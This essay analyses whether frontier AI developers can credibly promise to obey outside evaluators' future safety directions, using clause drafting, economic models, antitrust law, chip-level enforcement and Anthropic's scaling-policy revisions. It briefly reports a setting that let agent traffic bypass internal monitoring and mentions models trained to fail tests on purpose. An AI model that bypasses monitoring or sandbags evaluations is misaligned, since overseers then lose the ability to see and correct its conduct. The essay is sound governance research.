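# Can AI developers credibly promise to follow an outside evaluator's future safety directions?

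## What an open-ended safety promise is, and why it is hard to make

An open-ended safety promise is an AI developer's promise to follow safety instructions that an outside body may give it later, made before either side knows what those instructions will be. As of late 2026, no leading AI company is publicly known to have made one. Several have made related promises to let outsiders test their models, to let those outsiders publish what they learn, or to stop work under conditions that the companies wrote themselves.

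The developers discussed here are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models of their time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluator is a person or body outside the developer that examines its models, safeguards or conduct. Some evaluators are nonprofits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), and others are companies or government institutes. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they usually give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, either to learn what it can do or to catch it misbehaving. Some evaluators look at a company's safety procedures instead. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's offices and systems, with access closer to an employee's than to a customer's.

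### Why leave the content for later

People making an ordinary promise say what they will do, and AI developers have mostly tried to write their safety promises that way. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the standard form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to put them in place. For instance, if a model could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

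The trouble is that somebody has to know X and Y in advance. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that the main risks are poorly understood, so early rules may be ill-conceived and obstruct progress, but waiting for a mature science of risk could take decades and mean living with a lot of danger. Its partial answer is for companies to publish rough commitments early and keep revising them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that AI is advancing faster than the frameworks meant to govern it, and that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing the model and the software around it.

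Revision is sensible, but under an if-then commitment the developer usually does the revising. When companies pledged at the Seoul summit of May 2024 not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not hold below set thresholds, they added that their approaches "may evolve in the future", as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported. A developer that can rewrite the promised action when it becomes burdensome has promised less than it seems to have. An open-ended promise keeps the flexibility but gives it to the evaluator, who decides, once the facts are known, what the developer must do.

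A company might want to make such a promise partly because it may not trust its own future judgment. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers pursue capability, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. Managers who expect that pressure to make them overconfident might prefer to commit themselves beforehand. Another reason is that others do not trust the company. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments. On protecting model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, the average score was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of the low scores may reflect undisclosed work rather than neglect, but an outsider cannot tell which. One of their main demands is therefore that companies disclose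 how they keep their commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others have a market incentive to follow.

A developer that could show it had given up the option of weakening its standards would give customers, governments and rivals an assurance that a policy document does not. This is a form of precommitment, which means removing one's own later options, or making them less attractive, so that others can rely on what one will do.

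Merely agreeing to consult an evaluator would not achieve this, because the developer could still ignore the advice. A developer that would have followed the advice anyway gives up nothing by agreeing. The promise matters only when the evaluator wants something the developer would not otherwise do.

### Findings, recommendations and directions

An evaluator can issue findings, recommendations, or directions. A finding is a factual claim. A recommendation is advice that the developer may decline. A direction is an instruction that the developer has agreed or is legally required to follow.

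In one section of a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that section, with access to some non-public material, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is a blunt finding, and it is complete without any direction about what Anthropic should do next.

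Nearly all the field's vocabulary concerns assurance, which gives people grounds for believing something, rather than directions, which change what a company does. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them, and an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination that provides assurance that information is accurate or that a company is meeting a standard. A financial auditor can refuse to give a clean opinion on a company's accounts, which may hurt the company a great deal, but cannot order it to close a factory.

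Most evaluation today stops at findings and recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, states that outside assessments do not replace a company's internal safety processes and governance, and that a good assessment ends in recommendations that inform the developer's decision. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) goes much further than current practice. It proposes evaluators permanently on site, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a published reply in which the developer states which recommendations it will adopt. But the last step in its escalation process is to take a serious concern to a government body, and none of the steps lets the evaluator give the developer orders.

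It is also not always clear who inside the company would have to answer a recommendation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management. Most of the developers had no risk officer, board committee or internal audit team with clear responsibility for AI safety, although other industries would expect someone at each of these levels to have it.

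Bargaining power explains part of this. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before release, although the two had agreed on five. Under the evaluators' own voluntary standard, 20 or more are often necessary. An evaluator that cannot secure the fifth day it was promised has too little leverage to demand the right to direct a developer. Legislation has so far also focused mainly on assurance. The Illinois law SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues cite, requires large developers to hire a third party for an independent compliance audit each year. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe the terms for embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in late 2026.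 Those terms cover access, publication and redaction, but do not require the developers to follow evaluators' directions.

A developer's safety policy can promise extensive evaluation without saying what the developer must do about the results, and readers can easily miss the omission. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in these policies, codes promises to involve third parties separately from "consequence linkage", the action that a specified result obliges the developer to take. Even consequence linkage depends on a result specified in advance. Under an open-ended promise, the evaluator's instruction would itself oblige the developer to act.

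### A 60-day stop

Suppose an embedded evaluator discovers that the system for monitoring a developer's internal AI agents misses part of what they do. Charnock and colleagues report that METR found such a gap in a pilot at Anthropic, where changing a single setting relabelled agent traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring altogether. Suppose the evaluator then directs the developer to stop its largest training run for 60 days, until the monitoring works again. The developer's engineers think they can fix the fault in a week without stopping the run, and a competitor is about to release a new model.

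The closest published proposal to this situation is Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023). In the version they find most promising, several developers hire the same auditor, which tests all their frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, the other developers pause work on similar models, and nobody resumes without the auditor's permission. The scheme specifies in advance what kind of event triggers a pause and which activities stop, but it still requires judgment. Alaga and Schuett call the danger threshold one of the hardest parts to define, leave it open, and expect that whoever decides on resumption will need discretion. The 60-day order requires more judgment because the evaluator also chooses the remedy.

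The answers to four questions determine what a promise to obey such an order means. The same questions apply to older arrangements outside AI, such as a court order or settlement that places an outside monitor in a company to review its conduct and recommend changes.

1. Who decides what the company must do? It could be one evaluator, a panel or a public authority. Just for the decision to end a pause, Alaga and Schuett list the developer itself, a vote of all the developers, the auditor, an industry body and a regulator.
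2. What limits apply? The agreement may restrict directions to certain subjects, or cap their cost, length or number.
3. Who is the arbiter? Somebody has to decide, when the engineers say a week and the evaluator says 60 days, whether the developer must follow the direction. Alaga and Schuett suggest an independent arbitrator, for example a panel of experts, for disputes under a pausing contract.
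4. What follows a refusal? Possible answers include bad publicity, a contractual penalty, a court order, or nothing.

### Five ways to write the clause

The drafting of the promise largely settles the second question and often, less visibly, the third. The sample sentences below are invented.

| Form | Sample sentence | Effect on the 60-day order |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | "The Developer shall carry out every safety direction that the Evaluator gives." | The developer must stop. |
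| Bounded | "The Developer shall carry out any direction to pause training, up to a total of 90 days in a calendar year." | The developer must stop, and 30 days remain for the rest of the year. |
| Compatibility | "The Developer shall carry out every direction compatible with its legal duties, its finances and its competitive position." | The developer must stop unless the arbiter accepts that stopping is incompatible with one of the three. |
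| Follow or explain | "Within 14 days the Developer shall either carry out a direction or publish its reasons for declining." | The developer may carry on training if it publishes reasons. |
| Binding only if rivals are bound | "The Developer shall carry out directions for as long as every competitor named in Schedule A has accepted the same duty." | The developer must stop only if all the named competitors have signed and stayed in. |

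The unlimited clause is the clearest and the least believable. On the day of the order, the developer compares what it would lose by refusing with what it would lose by pausing for 60 days. Alaga and Schuett think a pause could lose a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, as well as market position. They add that in many jurisdictions it is hard or impossible to force a party to perform a contract of this kind, so a developer could pay the penalty and keep training. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency: a plan is the best available when it is adopted, but its maker will want to abandon it when the time comes to carry it out. Outsiders can foresee this, so they give the promise less weight.

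The clause is also dangerous to sign, even for a developer that fully intends to keep its word. The evaluator may be wrong. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that itself evaluates AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to make test results mean much outside the settings of the test. A stop ordered on a false alarm sets a developer back as much as a justified one, and under the unlimited clause the evaluator loses nothing, need not give reasons and faces no appeal. Such power could also attract people with other motives: Alaga and Schuett worry that, where different developers use different auditors, a developer that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

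A bounded clause limits the damage. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar limit on the length of an evaluator's review, so that the developer's commitment does not become too open-ended. But the drafters must guess how large an emergency will be. If the repair takes 120 days, a 90-day limit on the pause expires with the safeguard still broken. A clause that covers only pauses also doesn't let the evaluator order the developer to withdraw a model already in use, and Alaga and Schuett warn that a model may be so dangerous by the time it fails a test that pausing its training is not enough.

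How much a compatibility clause binds a developer depends mostly on who judges compatibility and by what standard. An exception for directions that would break the law is narrow, and a court can apply it. An exception for directions that would harm the developer's competitive position is broad, because any 60-day stop does so to some degree. If the developer also judges compatibility, it has promised to follow only the directions it is willing to follow. Current safety policies already give developers a smaller degree of this discretion. OpenAI's policy, as Charnock and colleagues quote it, provides for independent evaluation "when available and feasible", and Anthropic's has external parties conduct evaluations "as appropriate".

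"Follow or explain" is the form closest to what Charnock and colleagues recommend, and probably the easiest to get a developer to sign. It turns every direction back into a recommendation, because the developer can decline as long as it explains why in public. This can still be useful, since a developer that has to publish "we judged a week sufficient" will look very bad if the agents escape in week three. But the pressure depends on readers being able to judge the explanation, and the facts they would most need about a broken safeguard are often unsafe to publish until it is fixed.

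The last form addresses the risk that developers mention most, losing ground to a rival that did not stop. Alaga and Schuett think developers might accept an auditor with real power only if they trust it, its tests are sufficiently objective and their main competitors take part, and even this might not be enough. If a promise depends on competitors taking part, one of them can release everyone else by declining to sign. A direct agreement between competitors to stop work may also raise antitrust problems. Alaga and Schuett, who say they are not antitrust lawyers, imagine that separate contracts between each developer and a third party would avoid these problems.

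A promise without limits is hard to believe and dangerous to give, but adding broad enough exceptions may leave the developer committed to nothing. A useful clause would have to rule out the worst orders an evaluator might give and still hold the developer to the 60-day stop. Whether it did would depend on how much the developer would lose by stopping, how much it would lose by refusing, and how often the evaluator is mistaken, all of which can at least be modeled.

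## When the promise would be kept: a model with numbers

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) explains how governments can run into time inconsistency even when no one is stupid or short-sighted.

In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain. It could discourage building by announcing that it will never pay for dams and levees. But rational buyers know that the government will protect the houses once they are up. So they build, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents raise the same problem. A government encourages invention by promising inventors a temporary monopoly, but once the invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everyone copy it.

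Kydland and Prescott call a policy consistent if it is the best choice in each period, taking past decisions as given and assuming that later policymakers will choose in the same way. Their two-period proof shows why such a policy can do badly. In the first period, people act partly on their predictions of the second-period policy. A policymaker who waits until the second period to choose that policy takes those actions as fixed, and so ignores how predictions of the policy affected them. Waiting does no harm only if the predictions do not change what people do in the first period, or if what they do then makes no difference to the outcome.

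For an AI developer, π₂ is its response to an order such as the 60-day stop, and x₁ is everything other people did earlier because they expected the developer to obey. For example, a hospital might have signed a contract, a legislature might have left a bill in committee, and an engineer might have taken a job. The developer made its promise to bring about these decisions, but they have already been made when the order arrives, so it no longer needs to obey to get them.

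The economist Thomas Schelling described the remedy in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). An army that burns the bridge behind it can believably threaten to fight, because it can no longer retreat. Schelling applied the same reasoning to promises: the right to be sued is valuable to a company because it gives it the power to make a promise. A developer that wants to be believed must likewise arrange to lose something if it refuses to follow the evaluator's directions.

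### When refusing costs more than stopping

How much it must stand to lose is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the evaluator gives a direction that costs the developer C to follow. If the developer refuses, it pays a penalty P at once and nobody trusts it again. Being trusted is worth v per period, in contracts, lighter regulation and easier hiring. The developer values a benefit in the next period at a fraction δ (delta) of the same benefit today, a benefit two periods away at δ², and so on. The trust it would forfeit is therefore worth

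δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1−δ)

and it follows the direction if

C ≤ P + δv/(1−δ).

Suppose v is 10, δ is 0.9, there is no penalty, and money is counted in units of $10 million. The right-hand side is 0.9 × 10 / 0.1 = 90, so the developer obeys a direction that costs 60 and refuses one that costs 200. The contract would need a penalty of at least 110 to make the developer obey the second direction.

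δ measures more than patience. It also reflects the chance that the developer will still be in business next period and that its reputation will still matter. A race can cut it sharply. If managers believe that the first company to train the next model will take most of the market, they won't give up much today to be well regarded in two years' time. With δ at 0.6 the limit falls from 90 to 15, and the developer now refuses the direction that costs 60 unless the penalty is at least 45. The race probably raises C as well, because each day of the pause gives rivals another day's lead.

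This makes a record of past compliance hard to interpret. Suppose a developer has followed twenty directions that cost it 5 each, such as running another round of tests or delaying a feature by a week. Developers with limits of 15 and 90 would both have this record, since it shows only that the limit was at least 5. It is weak evidence that the developer would comply with a 60-day stop, and a developer that plans to refuse high-cost directions still has good reason to follow low-cost ones.

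The formula also assumes that everybody notices a refusal. If outsiders have only a 50% chance of finding out that the developer restarted its training run on day 40, the expected loss of trust halves and the limit drops from 90 to 45. An embedded evaluator would therefore make the promise more believable just by being in a position to see a restart.

The formula also leaves out the cost of future directions. A developer that wants to stay trusted must keep obeying, which makes trust worth less. If every period brings a one-in-ten chance of another direction that costs 60, the expected cost is 6 per period. The net value of trust then falls from 10 to 4 per period and the limit from 90 to 36, so the developer refuses even the first such direction. With these numbers, the promise holds only if directions costing 60 come no more than about once in 18 periods. This is a reason to limit the number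 of directions even if the evaluator never makes a mistake, since a developer may be able to keep a promise that covers only rare emergencies but not one that also covers routine directions.

The obvious fix is a larger penalty. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to the developer's revenue and making them large enough that a breach is prohibitively expensive. Whether a court would enforce such a penalty depends partly on company law. But even if the penalty is fully enforceable, with P at 110 the developer obeys a mistaken direction that costs 200 as readily as a correct one. So a developer that can bind itself to its promise must still decide how much of its judgment to hand over.

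### How much judgment to hand over

Bengt Holmström set out the standard model of this problem in 1977. A principal (here, the developer) has the right to make a decision, and an agent (the evaluator) knows the relevant facts but wants something slightly different. The principal can only decide which choices to allow, and cannot pay the agent to choose well.

Suppose the risk θ (theta) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and only the evaluator can see it. The developer wants the strictness of its precautions to equal θ. The evaluator wants it to equal θ + b, where b is how much stricter the evaluator is than the developer. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the strictness it wants and the strictness it gets. Let b be 0.2, and let a strictness of 1 mean a pause of 100 days. At a risk of 0.4, the developer would choose a 40-day pause if it knew the risk,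 while the evaluator orders 60 days.

If the developer keeps the whole decision but cannot see the risk, its best choice is a fixed strictness of 0.5, or a 50-day pause. Its expected loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083. If it follows every direction instead, it always pauses for 20 days more than it would like, and its loss is 0.2² = 0.040. The developer therefore does better by obeying an evaluator it considers too strict, because it loses less from the extra strictness than from acting without the evaluator's information. This holds as long as b is below about 0.29.

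The developer can do better still by capping directions at some strictness c. When the risk is below c − b, the evaluator orders what it wants and the developer loses b². When the risk is higher, the evaluator orders c, the strictest thing available. Adding up the loss over all levels of risk gives

L(c) = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³]/3.

The slope of this expression is b² − (1 − c)². It is zero when 1 − c = b, so the best cap is 1 − b. When b is 0.2, the best cap is 0.8, or 80 days, and the developer's expected loss falls to 0.029.

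Under an 80-day cap, the evaluator orders the full 80 days whenever the risk is above 0.6. Risks between 0.6 and 1 average 0.8, so 80 days is also what the developer would choose if it knew only that the risk was in that range. This is why the cap is set at 80 days. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives the same condition for a wider class of cases and notes that the cap should be lower the more biased the agent is.

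The analysis so far uses the developer's wishes as the standard. But b is a disagreement between the developer and the evaluator, and the evaluator may be right. People outside the company would suffer much of the harm from an AI accident, so the public may well want what the evaluator wants.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected loss | Public's expected loss if it shares the evaluator's aim |
|---|---|---|
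| Strictness fixed at 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.123 |
| Developer follows every direction | 0.040 | 0 |
| Directions capped at 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.021 |

The cap that suits the developer gives the public a loss of 0.021, all of it where the risk is above 0.6. At the highest risk, the public wants a 120-day pause and gets 80 days. If the public's view lay halfway between the two, at θ + 0.1, the same derivation would put the best cap for the public at 1.0, or 100 days, so it matters whose preferences set the limit in a bounded clause. Even the 80-day cap serves the public better than letting a fully informed developer do as it liked, which would give the public a loss of 0.040.

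A cap on its own remains the best limit in many settings where the model's convenient assumptions don't hold. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) shows that this is true whenever the two sides' preferences are close enough. Ball and Gao report an exception that Melumad and Shibano found in 1991. If the size of the disagreement changes enough with the level of risk, the principal should offer the agent just two options.

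A less comfortable exception arises when serious risk is rare. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) analyzes a case where θ follows an exponential distribution with scale parameter β, so low values are much more common than high ones. If b is larger than β, the principal does best to ignore the agent and fix the decision in advance. By this reasoning, a developer that disagrees with its evaluator by 0.2 and thinks risks are mostly near 0.1 would delegate nothing. Many people see AI catastrophes in roughly this way, as unlikely in any given month but terrible if they happen. Squared losses are probably the wrong measure here, because they make a shortfall of 0.4 only four times as bad as one of 0.2. A developer that gave the worst outcomes more weight would have more reason to delegate.

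*Relational Delegation* also connects the problem of keeping a promise with that of choosing its limits. When the evaluator orders 60 days, the developer can work out that the risk is 0.4 and that it would prefer 40 days. Nothing physically prevents it from restarting on day 41. Alonso and Matouschek describe delegated rights as "loaned, not owned", a phrase they borrow from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy.

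The condition for keeping the promise has the same form as in the first model, without the penalty. Under the best cap, the developer never wants to depart from an order by more than b, so its temptation to cheat is at most b², or 0.04 when b is 0.2. If it does cheat, evaluators start exaggerating because they expect it to trim their orders. The developer then discounts what they say, and they can credibly tell it only whether the risk is above or below 0.1. Its expected loss rises from 0.029 to 0.061 in every later period. With these numbers, the capped promise holds if δ is at least about 0.56, so it still holds, narrowly, in a race that cuts δ to 0.6.

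The result is encouraging for bounded clauses, but it depends on the 2004 model's assumption that everyone learns the true risk at the end of each period. This assumption often fails for safety decisions. When a developer obeys an order to stop a training run and nothing bad happens, people may never learn whether the run was dangerous, so neither side can show that the order was right.

### When the developer knows more

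In the 60-day dispute, the engineers claim to have their own information that they can fix the fault in a week. In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

Suppose that the developer sees the risk and the evaluator does not. If the evaluator had to give an order, it would choose 70 days, the average of what it would want across the possible levels of risk. The public's expected loss would then be 0.083, even if it shared the evaluator's aims exactly, compared with 0.040 if the somewhat laxer developer ignored the evaluator and did what it thought best. The public would prefer the evaluator's guess only if the disagreement between the developer and the evaluator exceeded about 0.29. In practice, the evaluator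 would ask the developer what to order, so the developer would regain real authority even though the contract stayed the same.

Most evaluators know little about the risk at first but can learn a good deal by investigating. Ball and Gao study this case, in which the agent must spend effort to discover the risk and may fail. Giving the agent discretion also encourages it to investigate, because its findings will affect the decision. When the bias is small, the best contract sets a cap and also forbids the middling decision that the agent would choose if it had learned nothing. With the numbers above, that decision is a stop of around 70 days. An evaluator that could order a short stop or a very long one, but not one of 70 days, would have to find out which was right.

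Few drafters would write such a clause, and for good reason. Ball and Gao acknowledge that the best contract in their model can force a decision that both sides would like to change once they know the facts. If the repair needs 70 days and both the developer and the evaluator know it, they will agree to ignore the gap, and the evaluator will learn that it can skip the investigation next time. A contract could apply the idea behind the gap more easily in other ways, for example by letting an evaluator order a few days' stop on suspicion but requiring it to document its findings before ordering two months.

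### Who judges compatibility

Economists call a contract incomplete if it does not specify what each side must do in every situation. An open-ended promise is deliberately incomplete. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory of such contracts around the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. A compatibility clause can return that right to the developer without making this obvious.

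Suppose the contract sets the penalty at 110, so that a developer with v at 10 and δ at 0.9 obeys directions costing up to 200. Suppose it also says that the developer has to follow a direction only if it is "compatible with its competitive position", and lets the developer decide whether it is. The developer can then declare the 60-day stop incompatible and owe no penalty, because refusing is not a breach. It risks only the loss of trust, which is worth at most 90. If outsiders accept the excuse half the time, the developer expects to lose 45, and if they always accept it, the developer loses nothing.

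The developer may be acting in good faith, since engineers who believe that a week is enough will think the other 53 days only help a competitor.

An independent arbiter restores the threat of the penalty, but the wording of the exception still matters. Directions that cost more usually do more competitive harm, so an arbiter who applied a "competitive position" exception faithfully would release the developer from the most expensive directions and hold it to the cheap ones, which it would have followed without any promise. The exception works like a cost cap with no stated amount. A clause that stated the amount, such as 5% of annual revenue, would be easier for outsiders to assess and harder for the developer to stretch. An exception for unlawful directions is safer, because a direction's cost usually has little to do with whether it is lawful.

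The contract also has to say what happens while the arbiter deliberates. If a ruling takes 30 days and the developer may keep training until then, the evaluator loses half of its 60-day stop even when it wins. If the developer must stop first, a mistaken order halts training for 30 days before the arbiter can overturn it. Stopping first seems better when the direction concerns an immediate danger, but a developer will want some limit on how often the evaluator can require it.

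### Promises that depend on rivals

Much of what a developer loses by stopping comes from competitors that don't stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international framework able to slow development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone.

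Suppose a stop costs the developer 60 in idle machines and delayed revenue, and another 140 in lost customers if its rivals carry on. Stopping alone costs 200, which exceeds the limit of 90, so the developer refuses. If its rivals stop too, the cost is only 60, so it obeys. This is an argument for making the promise binding only when rivals are also bound.

But a joint stop gives each company a new reason to break its promise. Suppose that any company that kept training while the others waited could take 100 worth of their business. Stopping then costs each company 60 plus the forgone 100, a total of 160, which is again above the limit of 90. Making the promise conditional on rivals stopping too therefore lowers the cost of keeping it, but the agreement still needs a penalty of at least 70 and someone to check that the machines are really idle.

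Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of coordinated pausing, which differ mainly in who monitors developers and who penalizes them. Voluntary pausing relies only on public pressure and whistleblowers. Under a pausing agreement, developers monitor one another and a contract sets penalties. In the third version, a shared auditor monitors developers, and in the fourth, a regulator monitors them and can impose fines. Voluntary pausing is the easiest to arrange, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others, and they think the law should eventually require developers to pause. They also warn that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and that developers could keep improving their algorithms during a pause, producing a sudden jump in capability when it ends.

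The main legal objection is that competitors who agree to slow down are agreeing to produce less. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the basic US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a court could treat a joint slowdown as a restriction on output. Courts condemn "naked" restrictions, whose only purpose is to limit production, without considering any benefits. If the restriction accompanies a legitimate collaboration, they apply the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. The law firm thinks a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that a court considers naked.

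Defenders of coordination reply that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe does not belong there. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence* cites David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who argues that such agreements increase output and competition. He also argues that they are protected by the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which a restriction can be lawful if it serves a wider legitimate project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told Clubic that the developers had weakened their position by talking about slowing down, when they could have emphasised writing safety protocols together and presented later releases only as a consequence.

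Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law covering certain safety conversations, while OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek an exemption and new regulations at the same time.

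Some of this disagreement disappears if we separate sharing safety information from agreeing on speed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the US antitrust agencies that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat data was unlikely to cause problems. Companies could share findings about dangerous models in much the same way. Discussions about release dates, training investment or the pace of development are much closer to what companies compete on. Each developer may slow its own work, but coordinating a slowdown with competitors carries more antitrust risk.

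A developer is therefore fairly safe if it promises on its own to follow an evaluator's directions, but not if it makes the promise conditional on a list of named competitors, even when each company signs a separate contract with the same evaluator. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and demanded the same terms from each. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy among the distributors, although there was no direct evidence that they had agreed with one another. Contracts with a shared auditor that all refer to one another look uncomfortably similar to that letter. Alaga and Schuett recommend that developers make their commitments independently and let the auditor pass on warnings. This would reduce the risk but also give each developer less assurance that the others will stop.

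The law remained unsettled in late 2026. Aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on competitor collaboration in December 2024 and had not replaced them as of July 2026. New guidance would clarify what the agencies intend to prosecute, but private parties could still sue. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit, possibly of this kind, over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress. A conditional promise that also excuses developers from following unlawful directions could fail if a court ruled against the coordination behind it.

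### Rules built into chips

Penalties and lost trust discourage refusal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to make it nearly impossible. Manufacturers would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This processor would inspect all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, and could block computations that break a set of rules. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

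One of the rules they describe would require an unexpired licence for computations above a certain size. An evaluator that issued the licences could halt the developer's largest training run by declining to renew the licence, rather than ordering a 60-day stop and hoping that the developer complied.

The rules can also change, as an open-ended promise requires. For example, the second processor could shut the chip down unless it installs an update every three months. But whoever controls the updates decides which rules the developer must follow. Petrie and colleagues say this could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states acting together. If the developer kept control, it would have committed itself to nothing. If it gave control to a single evaluator, that evaluator's mistakes would take effect before anyone could object. Under a contractual penalty, a developer that faces a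 disastrous order can pay 110 and disobey. A chip offers no such option unless its designers build one in. Petrie and colleagues do provide for some workloads that later rules could never forbid, which would serve the same purpose as a bounded clause.

The device could enforce only directions that someone can turn into rules about computation. It could check how much computing power a training run has used, or whether a developer has run a required test. It could not detect whether engineers have repaired the monitoring of their internal agents, so a person would still have to decide when to renew the licence. No one has yet devised a test that developers cannot train a model to fail on purpose to make it look less capable than it is. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the scheme is technically feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and on the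 complexity of the rules. A developer that does not train its models on such chips can still keep its machines running after a stop order and accept the consequences.

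## Anthropic's scaling policy and other developers' promises that changed

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023, Anthropic promised to meet safety standards that it had not yet written (Anthropic, 2023). Other leading developers followed with similar policies. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for later AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

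Anthropic's scaling policy differed from an open-ended promise to an evaluator because Anthropic itself would decide what the policy had left unspecified. The policy set no penalty for a breach, so the company's only incentive to follow it was the value of being trusted. By July 2026 Anthropic had issued nine versions.

### The 2023 version

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Its models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by making bioweapons easier to build, or if it showed early signs of being able to copy itself. Each level came with precautions for storing and releasing a model.

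Nobody could yet say what ASL-4 should require. Anthropic compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it" and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on". Specifically, it promised to describe ASL-4 capabilities and design tests for early signs of them before training its first ASL-3 model. It also promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards.

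Anthropic promised to test a model every three months and whenever its effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. The test thresholds would be low enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute before the model became dangerous. If a model crossed a threshold before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It could restart once it had defined the next level and put the storage precautions in place, or if it concluded that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one.

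Some other clauses made the promise easier to believe. Anthropic said it would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", which would make a pause cheaper. It also ruled out an obvious excuse by writing in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but even then it would consult governments before loosening its rules.

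The weak point was the amendment clause, which let Anthropic's board change any of this after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic had set up to hold it accountable. The board did not need the Trust's consent.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

| Version | Words on stopping | Duty to define the next level |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Define ASL-4, with tests for early signs of it, before first training an ASL-3 model |
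| October 2024 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Add ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and check a model against them before deploying it under ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | The same | Add any further thresholds that are needed while upgrading the safeguards |
| February 2026 | Delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" | None; Anthropic recommends safeguards for the whole industry instead |

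The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* kept the duty to pause but gave managers more ways to avoid having to pause. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could approve quicker or simpler interim measures if these gave the same assurance. With such measures available, Anthropic expected that stronger restrictions "should rarely be necessary". The same two people decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. If the policy was ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgment of one or the other. Anthropic also replaced its promise to arrange its finances for a pause with a promise to rehearse one and to warn "internal stakeholders" that it might happen.

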